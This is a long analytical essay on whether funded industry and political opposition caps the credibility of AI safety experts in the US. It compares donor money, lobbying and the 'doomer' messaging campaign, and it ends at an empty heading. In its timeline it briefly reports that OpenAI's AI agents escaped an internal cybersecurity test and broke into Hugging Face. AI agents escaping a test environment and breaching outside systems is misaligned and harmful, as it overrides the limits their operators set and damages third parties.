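# Funded opposition and the credibility of AI safety experts

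## What would it mean for opponents to cap the experts' credibility?

AI safety experts are researchers, evaluators and policy specialists who publicly warn that advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and advise governments on how to prevent it. Since 2025 they have faced well-funded opposition in the United States from venture capitalists, AI executives and their political allies, who pay for election advertising, lobbying and publicity in favour of light regulation. Some of these opponents dismiss the experts as "doomers", and President Trump joined them in September 2026.

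The experts want standing, meaning that an audience treats them as honest and competent and seeks their advice. If they lack it because they exaggerate or hide who funds them, they can earn it back by behaving better. But if rich and powerful people have set out to deny it to them, better behaviour may help only a little, and past some point not at all. That point would be the cap on their credibility, and they could not rise above it through better conduct while the opposition lasts.

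### The experts and their opponents

The best-known safety experts are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Others include evaluators, who test new models for dangerous abilities, and policy staff at groups such as the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024.

Being an eminent AI scientist does not by itself put someone in this group. The Markup (2024) reported that while that bill was before the legislature, Hinton and Bengio supported it and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it. A lawmaker could have taken Li's advice over Hinton's and Bengio's without anyone smearing them. Some of what looks like lost credibility is ordinary disagreement among people who know the field.

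Dario Amodei is a poor example of an independent expert, because he runs Anthropic, which sells the technology he warns about, and helps to fund Public First, a political network that backs candidates who favour stricter AI rules. Yet Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that Trump's circle regards him as the chief spokesperson for AI safety, so an attack on him can also damage the credibility of researchers who have never worked for his company. Attacks on effective altruism (EA) can have a similar effect. EA is a philanthropic movement that uses evidence to try to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have paid for much AI safety work. Amodei says he is not a member, and many other people who worry about AI aren't members either.

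The largest organised force on the other side is Leading the Future, a network built around super PACs. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it names its donors and does not coordinate with the candidates it helps. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws*, the network's backers at launch included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. He expected the network to help counter the case for regulation that Hinton and Bengio were making.

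Leading the Future also has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, its nonprofit status makes it a "dark money" group, which can pay for political messages without disclosing its donors. This matters for credibility because voters can look up who paid for a super PAC's advertisement but not who paid for one from Build American AI.

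Some opponents hold public office. According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and described the people who issue them as "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump doesn't need outside funding to post these attacks, so if his hostility limited the experts' credibility, it could keep doing so after the super PACs were gone. A limit that depended on funding could also last beyond his presidency.

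Many people who want light rules belong to neither camp. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues for light-touch regulation that still deals with core concerns. If experts lose to someone like him on the merits, their credibility has not been capped.

Much of the fight is about preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws. Several states have passed AI laws while Congress has not, and the industry would rather follow one national rule than fifty state ones. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force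 to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order is weaker than a statute, and opponents dispute whether a president can override state law at all.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a gentler form of preemption, called "floor preemption", in her rewrite of a House bill, the FRONTIER Act. State laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would give way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Broad preemption without a floor could wipe out what safety experts have won in the states, even if every member of Congress thought the experts honest and competent.

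### The conflict from 2024 to 2026

On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers test any model that cost more than $100 million to train, after what Fortune (2024) called an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others launched Leading the Future for the 2026 midterm elections. In June 2026 Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored his state's AI transparency law, lost a Democratic congressional primary. Leading the Future had spent heavily against him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. OpenAI later called the breach a "warning shot", according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI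 calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. In September 2026, after Amodei and other heads of AI companies had called for slower development, Trump and senior figures in his administration attacked the warnings and effective altruism, which Scribner (2026) described as an obscure philosophy in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that candidates of both AI funding networks won seats.

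### Trust, standing, access and law

People who say that the experts have "lost credibility" may mean that the public distrusts them, that lawmakers do not take them seriously, that officials will not meet them, or that their proposals do not become law. The first three describe the experts' standing with different audiences. The fourth is an outcome that depends on more than their standing.

Public trust is the hardest to judge from the evidence so far. By the November election, two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. That is weak evidence that they trust the experts who warn of harm, because the question was about AI and voters had other reasons for alarm. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, singles out opposition to data centres, and a person can come to dislike AI because of the data centre planned for her town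 without ever having heard of Bengio.

Lawmakers have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with Democratic and Republican co-chairs and more than two dozen members (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction by drawing on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community, a list that does not include independent safety researchers. The caucus shows that members of Congress take the subject seriously, but it is unclear whose advice they will take. Trahan's rewrite is a slightly better sign for the experts. It would add disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. That idea probably came to her office from specialists rather than from the campaign against data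 centres.

Experts' access to policymakers depends on who controls it. When some of Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. The official did not comment on Amodei's honesty or expertise. The request came months before the September attacks, so those attacks cannot explain the officials' advice. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council in the same week in September that a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House, as Yáñez-Richards (2026) reported in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

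California's SB 1047 shows best why influence on law needs separate treatment. The state Senate approved the bill by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, by 41 to 9. The governor then vetoed it, although he agreed with its supporters about the danger. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote "I agree with the author" that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve.

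Newsom rejected the bill's remedy. In effect, he believed the safety experts about the threat but not, or not enough of them, about how to address it. The bill singled out models by the cost and amount of computing needed to train them. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict rules even when it did something trivial. He wanted a rule based on empirical study of where the technology was heading, and he proposed a task force to work on new guardrails under Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill.

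Readers need not take a veto letter at face value, because a governor who blocks a bill that passed both chambers by wide margins has good reason to sound sympathetic, and the lobbying was heavy. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that every major AI company either was lobbying against the bill or belonged to a trade group that was, though it cautioned that members do not always share their trade group's position. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that the campaign was out of proportion to public opinion, since polls showed broad support for safety rules. Even a supporter of the bill, writing on the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought Andreessen Horowitz was the loudest of several major opponents but perhaps not the most politically influential.

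The companies did not need to discredit Hinton or Bengio to win. Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and Meta said it would deter innovation. A governor can find those arguments persuasive, or find the people making them too important to oppose, and still think the scientists are right about the risk. Counting every lost vote as a loss of credibility will therefore overstate how much the opposition has damaged the experts' reputation.

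The federal rules widen the gap. A bill must pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the midterms that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will hold 56 seats. The experts could persuade every one of those senators and still be four votes short, and any bill that did pass would face a hostile president. Opposition doesn't always succeed, though. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, an AI transparency law, in December 2025, about four months after Leading the Future named New York as one of the first four states where it would operate.

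### Three strengths of the ceiling claim

A test for a ceiling on the experts' credibility would use one audience, such as the members of a congressional committee, and keep the opposition's money and messages the same. Only the experts' conduct would vary: how accurate and well hedged their forecasts are, whether they disclose who pays them, and whether they admit errors. The claim that opponents "cap" the experts' credibility then has three versions.

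- **Strong:** above a certain level, no improvement in conduct raises the experts' standing while the opposition lasts.
- **Middle:** the opposition takes something off their standing at every level of conduct, but better conduct still raises it.
- **Weak:** the opposition takes nothing from experts who make no mistakes, and only makes real mistakes cost more.

With invented numbers, on a scale of standing from 0 to 100, the versions come out like this:

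| | Flawless conduct | Minor lapses | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposition | 80 | 70 | 55 |
| Strong: nobody rises above 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| Middle: everybody loses 20 points | 60 | 50 | 35 |
| Weak: every mistake costs double | 80 | 60 | 30 |

The flawless expert ends at 60 under both the strong and the middle version, so a blameless scientist whom Congress unjustly ignores doesn't prove that there is a ceiling. The versions differ in how much they reward improvement. An expert who cleans up minor lapses gains nothing under the strong version, 10 points under the middle one, and 20 under the weak one, which is twice what she would gain if she had no opponents. An expert who believes the strong version should therefore put little further effort into her conduct and much more into weakening the opposition or finding other audiences. One who believes the weak version should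 be stricter with herself than ever.

The effect may differ by audience. Trump has tied the AI warnings to climate change, which he also calls a hoax, and anyone who accepts that link has little reason to ask whether a particular forecast was careful. Members of Congress who were afraid of angry voters in November have more reason to ask. Opponents could therefore limit the experts' credibility at the White House but not in Congress.

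If a group of experts improved their conduct and their credibility then rose past the supposed limit, with the same audience and no let-up in the attacks, that would be evidence against the strong version. Anyone who claims there is a limit has to say beforehand what it is, because otherwise they can raise it each time someone passes it. The better conduct must also be what caused the rise. If the House caucus exists because of the Hugging Face breach, then an outside event raised the experts' credibility, and the strong version could still be true. It would matter much less, though, because one bad week in July would have been enough to raise the limit.

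Testing the middle version means comparing experts with equally clean records, some of whom opponents have attacked and some of whom they have left alone. It would count against this version if the attacked experts had equal or higher standing. Higher standing is more plausible than it sounds, since Transformer notes an argument that Leading the Future's campaign only raised Bores's profile. He was a candidate, not a scientist, and he lost, but attention can also raise the profile of a little-known researcher. If such gains carried experts past the limit, they would count against the strong version too.

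The best evidence against the weak version would be an expert who loses standing under attack despite having made no relevant mistake. In the White House memo, a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families" and listed abortion and veganism among the movement's associations. The memo names Amodei as one of the network's builders, though Curi and Caputo point out that it does not tie those subjects directly to him. If he lost standing because of the memo, a bad forecast was not the cause. But officials had already found him too odd to meet the president, so the memo may have changed no one's mind. A fair test needs readers who had no opinion of him before they saw it.

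## Who pays for the opposition, and how does its money compare with the safety side's?

The White House memo cost almost nothing to write and circulate, but election advertising, lobbying and paid publicity cost money. If the experts' opponents can always buy more of these, that could hold down the experts' standing whatever the experts do. It is harder than it should be to find out whether the opponents can outspend the safety side, because both sides announce bigger totals than the law makes them disclose, and some published totals add the two sides together.

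In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the watchdog Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms. That total is a fair measure of the industry's political weight, but it overstates the opposition's budget because it includes gifts from Anthropic, whose money supports stricter rules.

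### Leading the Future's donors

Leading the Future's main committee collects donations and passes most of the money to sister committees, which buy the advertising. One of these, Think Big, works on Democratic races, and another, American Mission, works on Republican ones, so the network can help friendly candidates in both parties. The network copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist.

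Four people gave $75 million of the whole network's $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's tracker *Leading the Future*, which is built on filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and the same again in February 2026. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The AI search company Perplexity also backed the launch. The largest of the other gifts on the tracker's list is $500,000 from Ron Conway, a veteran Silicon Valley investor.

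The network claims much more. It announced over $100 million at its launch and more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) attributed a figure of $125 million, from between those two announcements, to FEC filings. But NOTUS, a Washington news site, got that figure from the committee itself, which was including its nonprofits, and they don't file the same reports. NDTV Profit described the $140 million as "committed", and donors can go back on a commitment.

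Leading the Future told reporters that its network entered 2026 with $70 million in cash, but it reported to the FEC that its main committee held $39.3 million on 1 January (Leading the Future, 2026). If both figures are right, the affiliated groups held about $31 million between them. Some of those groups are dark-money nonprofits, so part of that money might not appear in the filings.

Spending totals can also count the same dollar twice. By 14 October the main committee had paid out $52.2 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. The better measure is independent expenditure, which is money that an outside group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Citation Needed put the network's total on that measure at $37.3 million by late November. Think Big accounted for $18.5 million and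 American Mission for $16.3 million. The other $2.5 million came from Building the Future, a committee that appeared in mid-October to support candidates friendly to data centres. It spent everything on one Senate race in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*.

This network's donors are easier to identify than the recipients of its spending. A super PAC has to list the firms it buys services from. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes its May 2026 complaint to the FEC, which alleges that Think Big and American Mission evaded this rule by each sending nearly all its payments to a single company. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that the two companies registered in Delaware on the same day, gave mail centres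 as their addresses and had received over $10 million by then. By late October the total was more than $30 million, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The complaint is an allegation, and super PACs commonly use a general contractor. But if the contractor passes the money to advertising firms, pollsters and publicists, outsiders can't trace which of them did what, so it will be harder to tell whether anyone is coordinating the attacks on the experts.

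### Donors who withdrew

Brockman had planned to give another $25 million in 2026. In September he and his wife backed out, and he told people that the super PAC, Leading the Future, had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). In May, OpenAI employees had pressed Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, about its links to the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June the company published a post distancing itself from the group. Employees grew angrier after Bores was defeated later that month.

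Conway followed in mid-October. He was the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, and his spokesperson said he would not give again. He then started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats.

The two withdrawals differ greatly in size. Brockman's second gift would have added about a third to everything the network's super PACs had reported raising. Conway's half a million was less than 1 percent of that total, though losing him made it harder for the network to present itself as bipartisan. Neither loss left the network short of cash before the election, and it still reported $34 million in hand in late October. It also kept Andreessen and Horowitz, who had provided about two-thirds of the money that Citation Needed traces to named donors.

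The reaction of his own staff drove Brockman away. AI researchers are scarce and can leave, which gives them leverage over him that safety experts outside the company don't have. If the opposition's money does limit the experts' standing, that limit may therefore depend on a few rich people and how much embarrassment each will tolerate.

### Groups that keep their donors private

Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, pays for issue advertising, which promotes a cause rather than a candidate. When the group launched in October 2025, Axios reported that it was preparing a multimillion-dollar campaign. The people involved disagree about whether OpenAI has funded it. Nathan Leamer, its executive director, told Transformer in May 2026 that four entities, including OpenAI, funded his project. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that no part of the network had ever received money from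 OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

These statements may be compatible. Leamer also said that Leading the Future funds his group, so the Brockmans' $25 million could have reached Build American AI indirectly. He may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman. He also said that the "corporate funders all have a say", which Leading the Future denies too.

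Federal election records would not show everything the group has spent. As Popular Information's *$1.4 billion in dark money* explains, a television advertisement goes unrecorded if it doesn't tell people how to vote and airs more than 60 days before the general election. Online and postal advertisements that don't tell people how to vote are never recorded. Advertisements about how dangerous China's AI is, or how foolish the "doomers" are, will usually fall outside these records, so the spending most likely to damage a scientist's reputation also leaves the fewest public records.

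Two other nonprofits can keep their donors private. Innovation Council Action, which David Sacks backs, planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores in deciding whom to help. Alliance for the Future, which started in 2024, campaigns against AI safety legislation.

Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections and announced budgets of $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for another in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). By 22 June 2026, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, had found only $1.9 million of spending by Meta. Counting the full $65 million in the opposition's total would have greatly overstated its spending at that point. The announced budgets may still have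 influenced state legislators who had read about them and were deciding whether to sponsor a bill.

### Public First and Anthropic

Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the rival network, which is structured much like Leading the Future's. A dark-money nonprofit, Public First Action, is at the top. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and a third super PAC, Public First, passes money to the other two.

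Anthropic has disclosed its gifts to Public First Action, which were $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million announced on 21 July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. The condition is weaker than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's issue campaigns, other donors' money can go to elections instead.

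Anthropic's staff have given directly to the super PACs, where no such condition applies. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Dario Amodei on 4 May 2026 and about $2.2 million more from five of his employees, including Jan Leike, a well-known safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI. These are personal gifts, as the Brockmans' were, so anyone who counts Brockman's $25 million as OpenAI's money should also count Amodei's $1 million as Anthropic's.

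Public First Action says it has raised $80 million. Scripps News reported in September that half of this came from Anthropic, and the donors of the rest are mostly unknown. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* noted that nobody could confirm the total. Public First Action announced the $80 million around the time of Colorado's primary at the end of June, about three weeks before Anthropic's second gift became public, so either the total already included promised money or it should have risen since.

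The same article found that Public First Action had sent $2 million to the Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latino politicians. The fund then spent $2 million on the Colorado primary that Manny Rutinel won. The arrangement was legal, and Public First's spokesperson said that the fund had chosen its own advertisements. But a network whose stated aims include transparency had kept an AI group's role hidden from voters until after the primary.

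The public knows less about who paid for Public First's election advertising than about who paid for Leading the Future's. Koltai traced about $24 million from Public First Action to its three super PACs. If Anthropic's condition covers both of its gifts, and Public First Action complied, none of that money was Anthropic's, and it came from people whose names are not public. Leading the Future's super PACs name donors such as Andreessen and Brockman but hide the firms they pay.

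### Who spent more on the midterms?

After the November election, Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent "at least $54 million". On those figures, the safety side spent slightly more.

In the federal filings, by contrast, the opposition is about 40 percent ahead. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* puts that committee's independent expenditure at $18.5 million by 1 December, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* puts its Republican counterpart's at $7.9 million. Together that is $26.4 million, compared with $37.3 million for Leading the Future.

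Part of the difference is money that federal filings on independent expenditure leave out. The filings don't cover state races, so they omit the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. They also don't list the $2 million that went through the Latino Victory Fund under Public First's name. But gaps like these explain only a few million dollars. Public First's own total of $63 million exceeds its recorded independent expenditure of $26.4 million by about $37 million, and without a breakdown it isn't possible to say how much of that went on issue campaigns, gifts to other groups or overheads. The $63 million is less certain than the $26.4 million. Leading the Future's $54 million also exceeds its filings, though by less.

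A single primary distorts the comparison as well. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, more than half of its independent expenditure for the whole election, and Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him. Outside that race, Leading the Future outspent Public First by $29.1 million to $11.3 million. Safety donors nearly matched the opposition overall because they put so much into one candidate, who lost. In most other races where the opposition spent money, safety donors spent little or nothing. Other groups spent money in a few of those races. Guardrails Alliance, which is critical of the AI industry, spent over $1 million in each of two races, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

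Neither network was large by that year's standards. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk gave $486 million to Republican candidates and committees, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*.

This election money probably couldn't do much to the experts' standing with voters either. Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. An advertisement that calls a Texan Republican a "MAGA warrior" gives voters no information about Bengio. Any effect is on politicians, who may notice who paid for it and become more careful about the advice they take.

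### The balance by channel

The table compares the two sides. "Self-reported" marks totals for which the organisation itself is the only source. The lobbying and grant figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

| Channel | Opposition | Safety side | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $80.8 million (to November 2026); over $140 million (self-reported, April 2026) | $80 million (self-reported, mid-2026) | Citation Needed and Axios; Scripps News |
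| Elections, independent expenditure | $37.3 million (to late November 2026) | $26.4 million (to 1 December 2026) | FEC data in Citation Needed and Transformer |
| Elections, wider totals | At least $54 million (November 2026) | Over $63 million (self-reported, November 2026) | NDTV Profit |
| Issue advertising | Undisclosed; a multimillion-dollar campaign planned in October 2025 | Undisclosed; Anthropic's $40 million (February and July 2026) is available for it | Axios; Sledge |
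| Federal lobbying, all subjects | Meta over $20 million; Nvidia, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz under $10 million each (2025) | Anthropic under $10 million (2025) | Companies' disclosures, rounded |
| Research and advocacy grants | No comparable total | Hundreds of millions of dollars since the mid-2010s | Approximate |

In elections, the two sides are close enough that which one is ahead depends on how one counts. Issue advertising is the hardest channel to judge. Anthropic's $40 million is the largest sum anyone has publicly set aside for something other than elections, which suggests that the safety side is not short of money here. Leading the Future announced $140 million, but only $80.8 million appears in the filings. Some of the remaining $59 million or so may have gone to Build American AI, and some may be pledges that were never paid, perhaps including Brockman's cancelled $25 million.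 The opposition could therefore be well ahead or well behind in issue advertising.

Lobbying spending is clearly lopsided. Companies that lobby Congress must report their spending each quarter, and Meta spends several times as much as Anthropic. The safety nonprofits also lobby, on much smaller budgets. But the reports don't divide spending by subject, and only part of what Meta and Nvidia spend concerns the rules that safety experts want. Meta also lobbies on privacy and children's safety, and export controls on chips matter a great deal to Nvidia. Counting OpenAI simply as an opponent is also questionable, since it criticised Leading the Future's tactics in a June post.

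Even when discounted, the imbalance in lobbying matters more than the one in elections, because lobbyists deal with the people whose opinion of the experts matters most for policy. A congressional aide who hears from Meta's staff every month and from an independent evaluator once a year will know Meta's arguments better, even if she thinks the evaluator is more honest and has heard no criticism of him.

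The safety side receives far more grant money than its opponents. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. The Future of Life Institute, which both campaigns and makes grants, received a very large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. Much of this money pays for technical research, and no donor has built a similar grant programme for critics of AI safety. But the safety side's grants are spread over about a decade, while the opposition raised most of its political money in about a year.

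Unlike campaign money, these grants pay the salaries of people who test models and write the papers that officials read. The experts' reputation for competence depends on that work, and Leading the Future can't buy an equivalent by the next election.

These rows exclude gifts to Trump, where the opposition's advantage may be greatest. Brockman gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in 2025, according to Obsolete, as much as he and his wife gave to Leading the Future. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to the same cause late in the 2026 campaign. Donors can have many reasons for supporting a president, from taxes to cryptocurrency, so these sums shouldn't be counted as spending against the experts. But the gifts give three of the opposition's main funders a claim on the attention of the White House, the audience that has treated the experts worst. The gifts from Anthropic and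 its staff to Public First won't give Amodei a similar claim.

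## How does the "doomer" campaign work, and is it coordinated?

The message that Trump took up in September 2026 was almost a year old. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed on X that Americans distrusted AI because rich donors had paid to frighten them. Sacks called the donors and the groups they fund the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

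Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a moratorium on advanced AI. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors connected with effective altruism, among them Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sacks said this money had changed public opinion, and cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

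The polling doesn't support him. China and the United States differ in many ways unrelated to Moskovitz's grants. And if the donors had bought Americans' distrust, Americans should fear what the donors fear, mainly human extinction or a comparable disaster. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks this lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt called by far the largest donor, told Roytburg that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognise.

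### From Sacks to the White House

"Doomer" began mostly as an online insult for people who think AI will probably destroy humanity. Companies and politicians now use it much more broadly. When Congress considered making chipmakers offer their best chips to American buyers before Chinese ones, Nvidia blamed the idea on left-wing paranoia and "A.I. doomers", according to the press report *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*. But Republicans had proposed the rules, and people who want such limits usually worry about China's power, not extinction.

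After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in 2026, industry figures including OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. In July, Rep. Gooden's office (2026) published a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign-linked advocacy networks were steering American debates about AI in China's interest.

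On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sacks and the other hosts of his podcast, *All-In*, suggested that the alarm that followed was a "psyop", a psychological operation, tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. On 14 September Trump called the warnings part of a conspiracy to sabotage the country and his legacy. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he grouped them with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. The same day he phoned the podcast's conference during an on-stage interview with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and told the audience that the robots would not take over.

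Around the same time, the White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies and publishes its findings in *Model Republic*.

The memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House the following week. Its author wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "foreigners over citizens" and "possible machine minds over Americans". The memo names Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario, brings in her husband, who once led a philanthropy devoted to AI safety, and calls these family ties "The Anthropic knot". It also makes a point of mentioning Bankman-Fried. Curi and Caputo point out that Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement. Daniela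 Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term effective altruism, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, said it was not a theme there.

Trump's adviser made the argument on the adviser's own podcast, and Trump then repeated it in his posts. These public statements do not prove that there was a hidden plan.

### What the attackers go after

The attacks target experts' competence, motives, party affiliation or membership in a movement. Good conduct helps an expert a good deal against attacks on her competence, somewhat against attacks on her motives, and almost not at all against attacks on her party affiliation or membership in a movement.

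Attacks on safety experts' motives take two forms. The first is that they serve hidden interests. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, separately alleged that some safety advocates served themselves or hidden billionaires. The groups Zeff spoke to called this an attempt to intimidate them. The second is the charge of regulatory capture, that the experts want rules that protect the companies they claim to restrain. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accuses Dario Amodei of seeking a cartel in which compliance costs would shut out smaller firms.

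That second charge applies more to Amodei than to a professor with no stake in any AI company. But the first applies to anyone who has accepted a grant from Moskovitz's or Tallinn's funds. If she discloses the grant herself, opponents can't expose it, but they can still cite it. She could turn the money down, though few other donors fund this kind of work. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg the obvious answer that a risk is no less real because some rich people believe in it.

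Attacks on membership don't depend on what an expert says or does in her work. Amodei denied membership, but the memo included him anyway. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticized METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, a few days after Amodei had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. In its summary, the report objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR collaborates with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets much of its money from the federal government. Neither objection is a reason to think that METR measures models badly, so METR could not answer either one by improving its tests.

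The same article presents some safety researchers as "regulatory migrants" from the study of disinformation, including one who had favoured special censorship measures against Trump. Sacks likewise says that the "complex" he describes includes former Biden officials, and Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Experts who avoid partisan jobs and posts may still be called partisan, given that Nvidia described rules written by Republicans as left-wing.

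Attacks on competence are different because they can be right. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article that sides with Sacks, noted that Coxon had produced no document, data or hidden incident. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said "No, not yet". The article argued that the press had treated a forecast as a leak. That is a fair complaint, though it would not apply to an evaluator who publishes her tests. Some of these critics are not industry allies. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, called X a right-wing propaganda site but also dismissed Coxon, pointing out that he was 27 and had spent four months at Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity as a whole.

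Even here, being careful protects an expert only partly, because nobody can verify a forecast of catastrophe in advance. If she shows that a model did something dangerous in a test, a critic can still reply that the test was artificial.

### What the money bought

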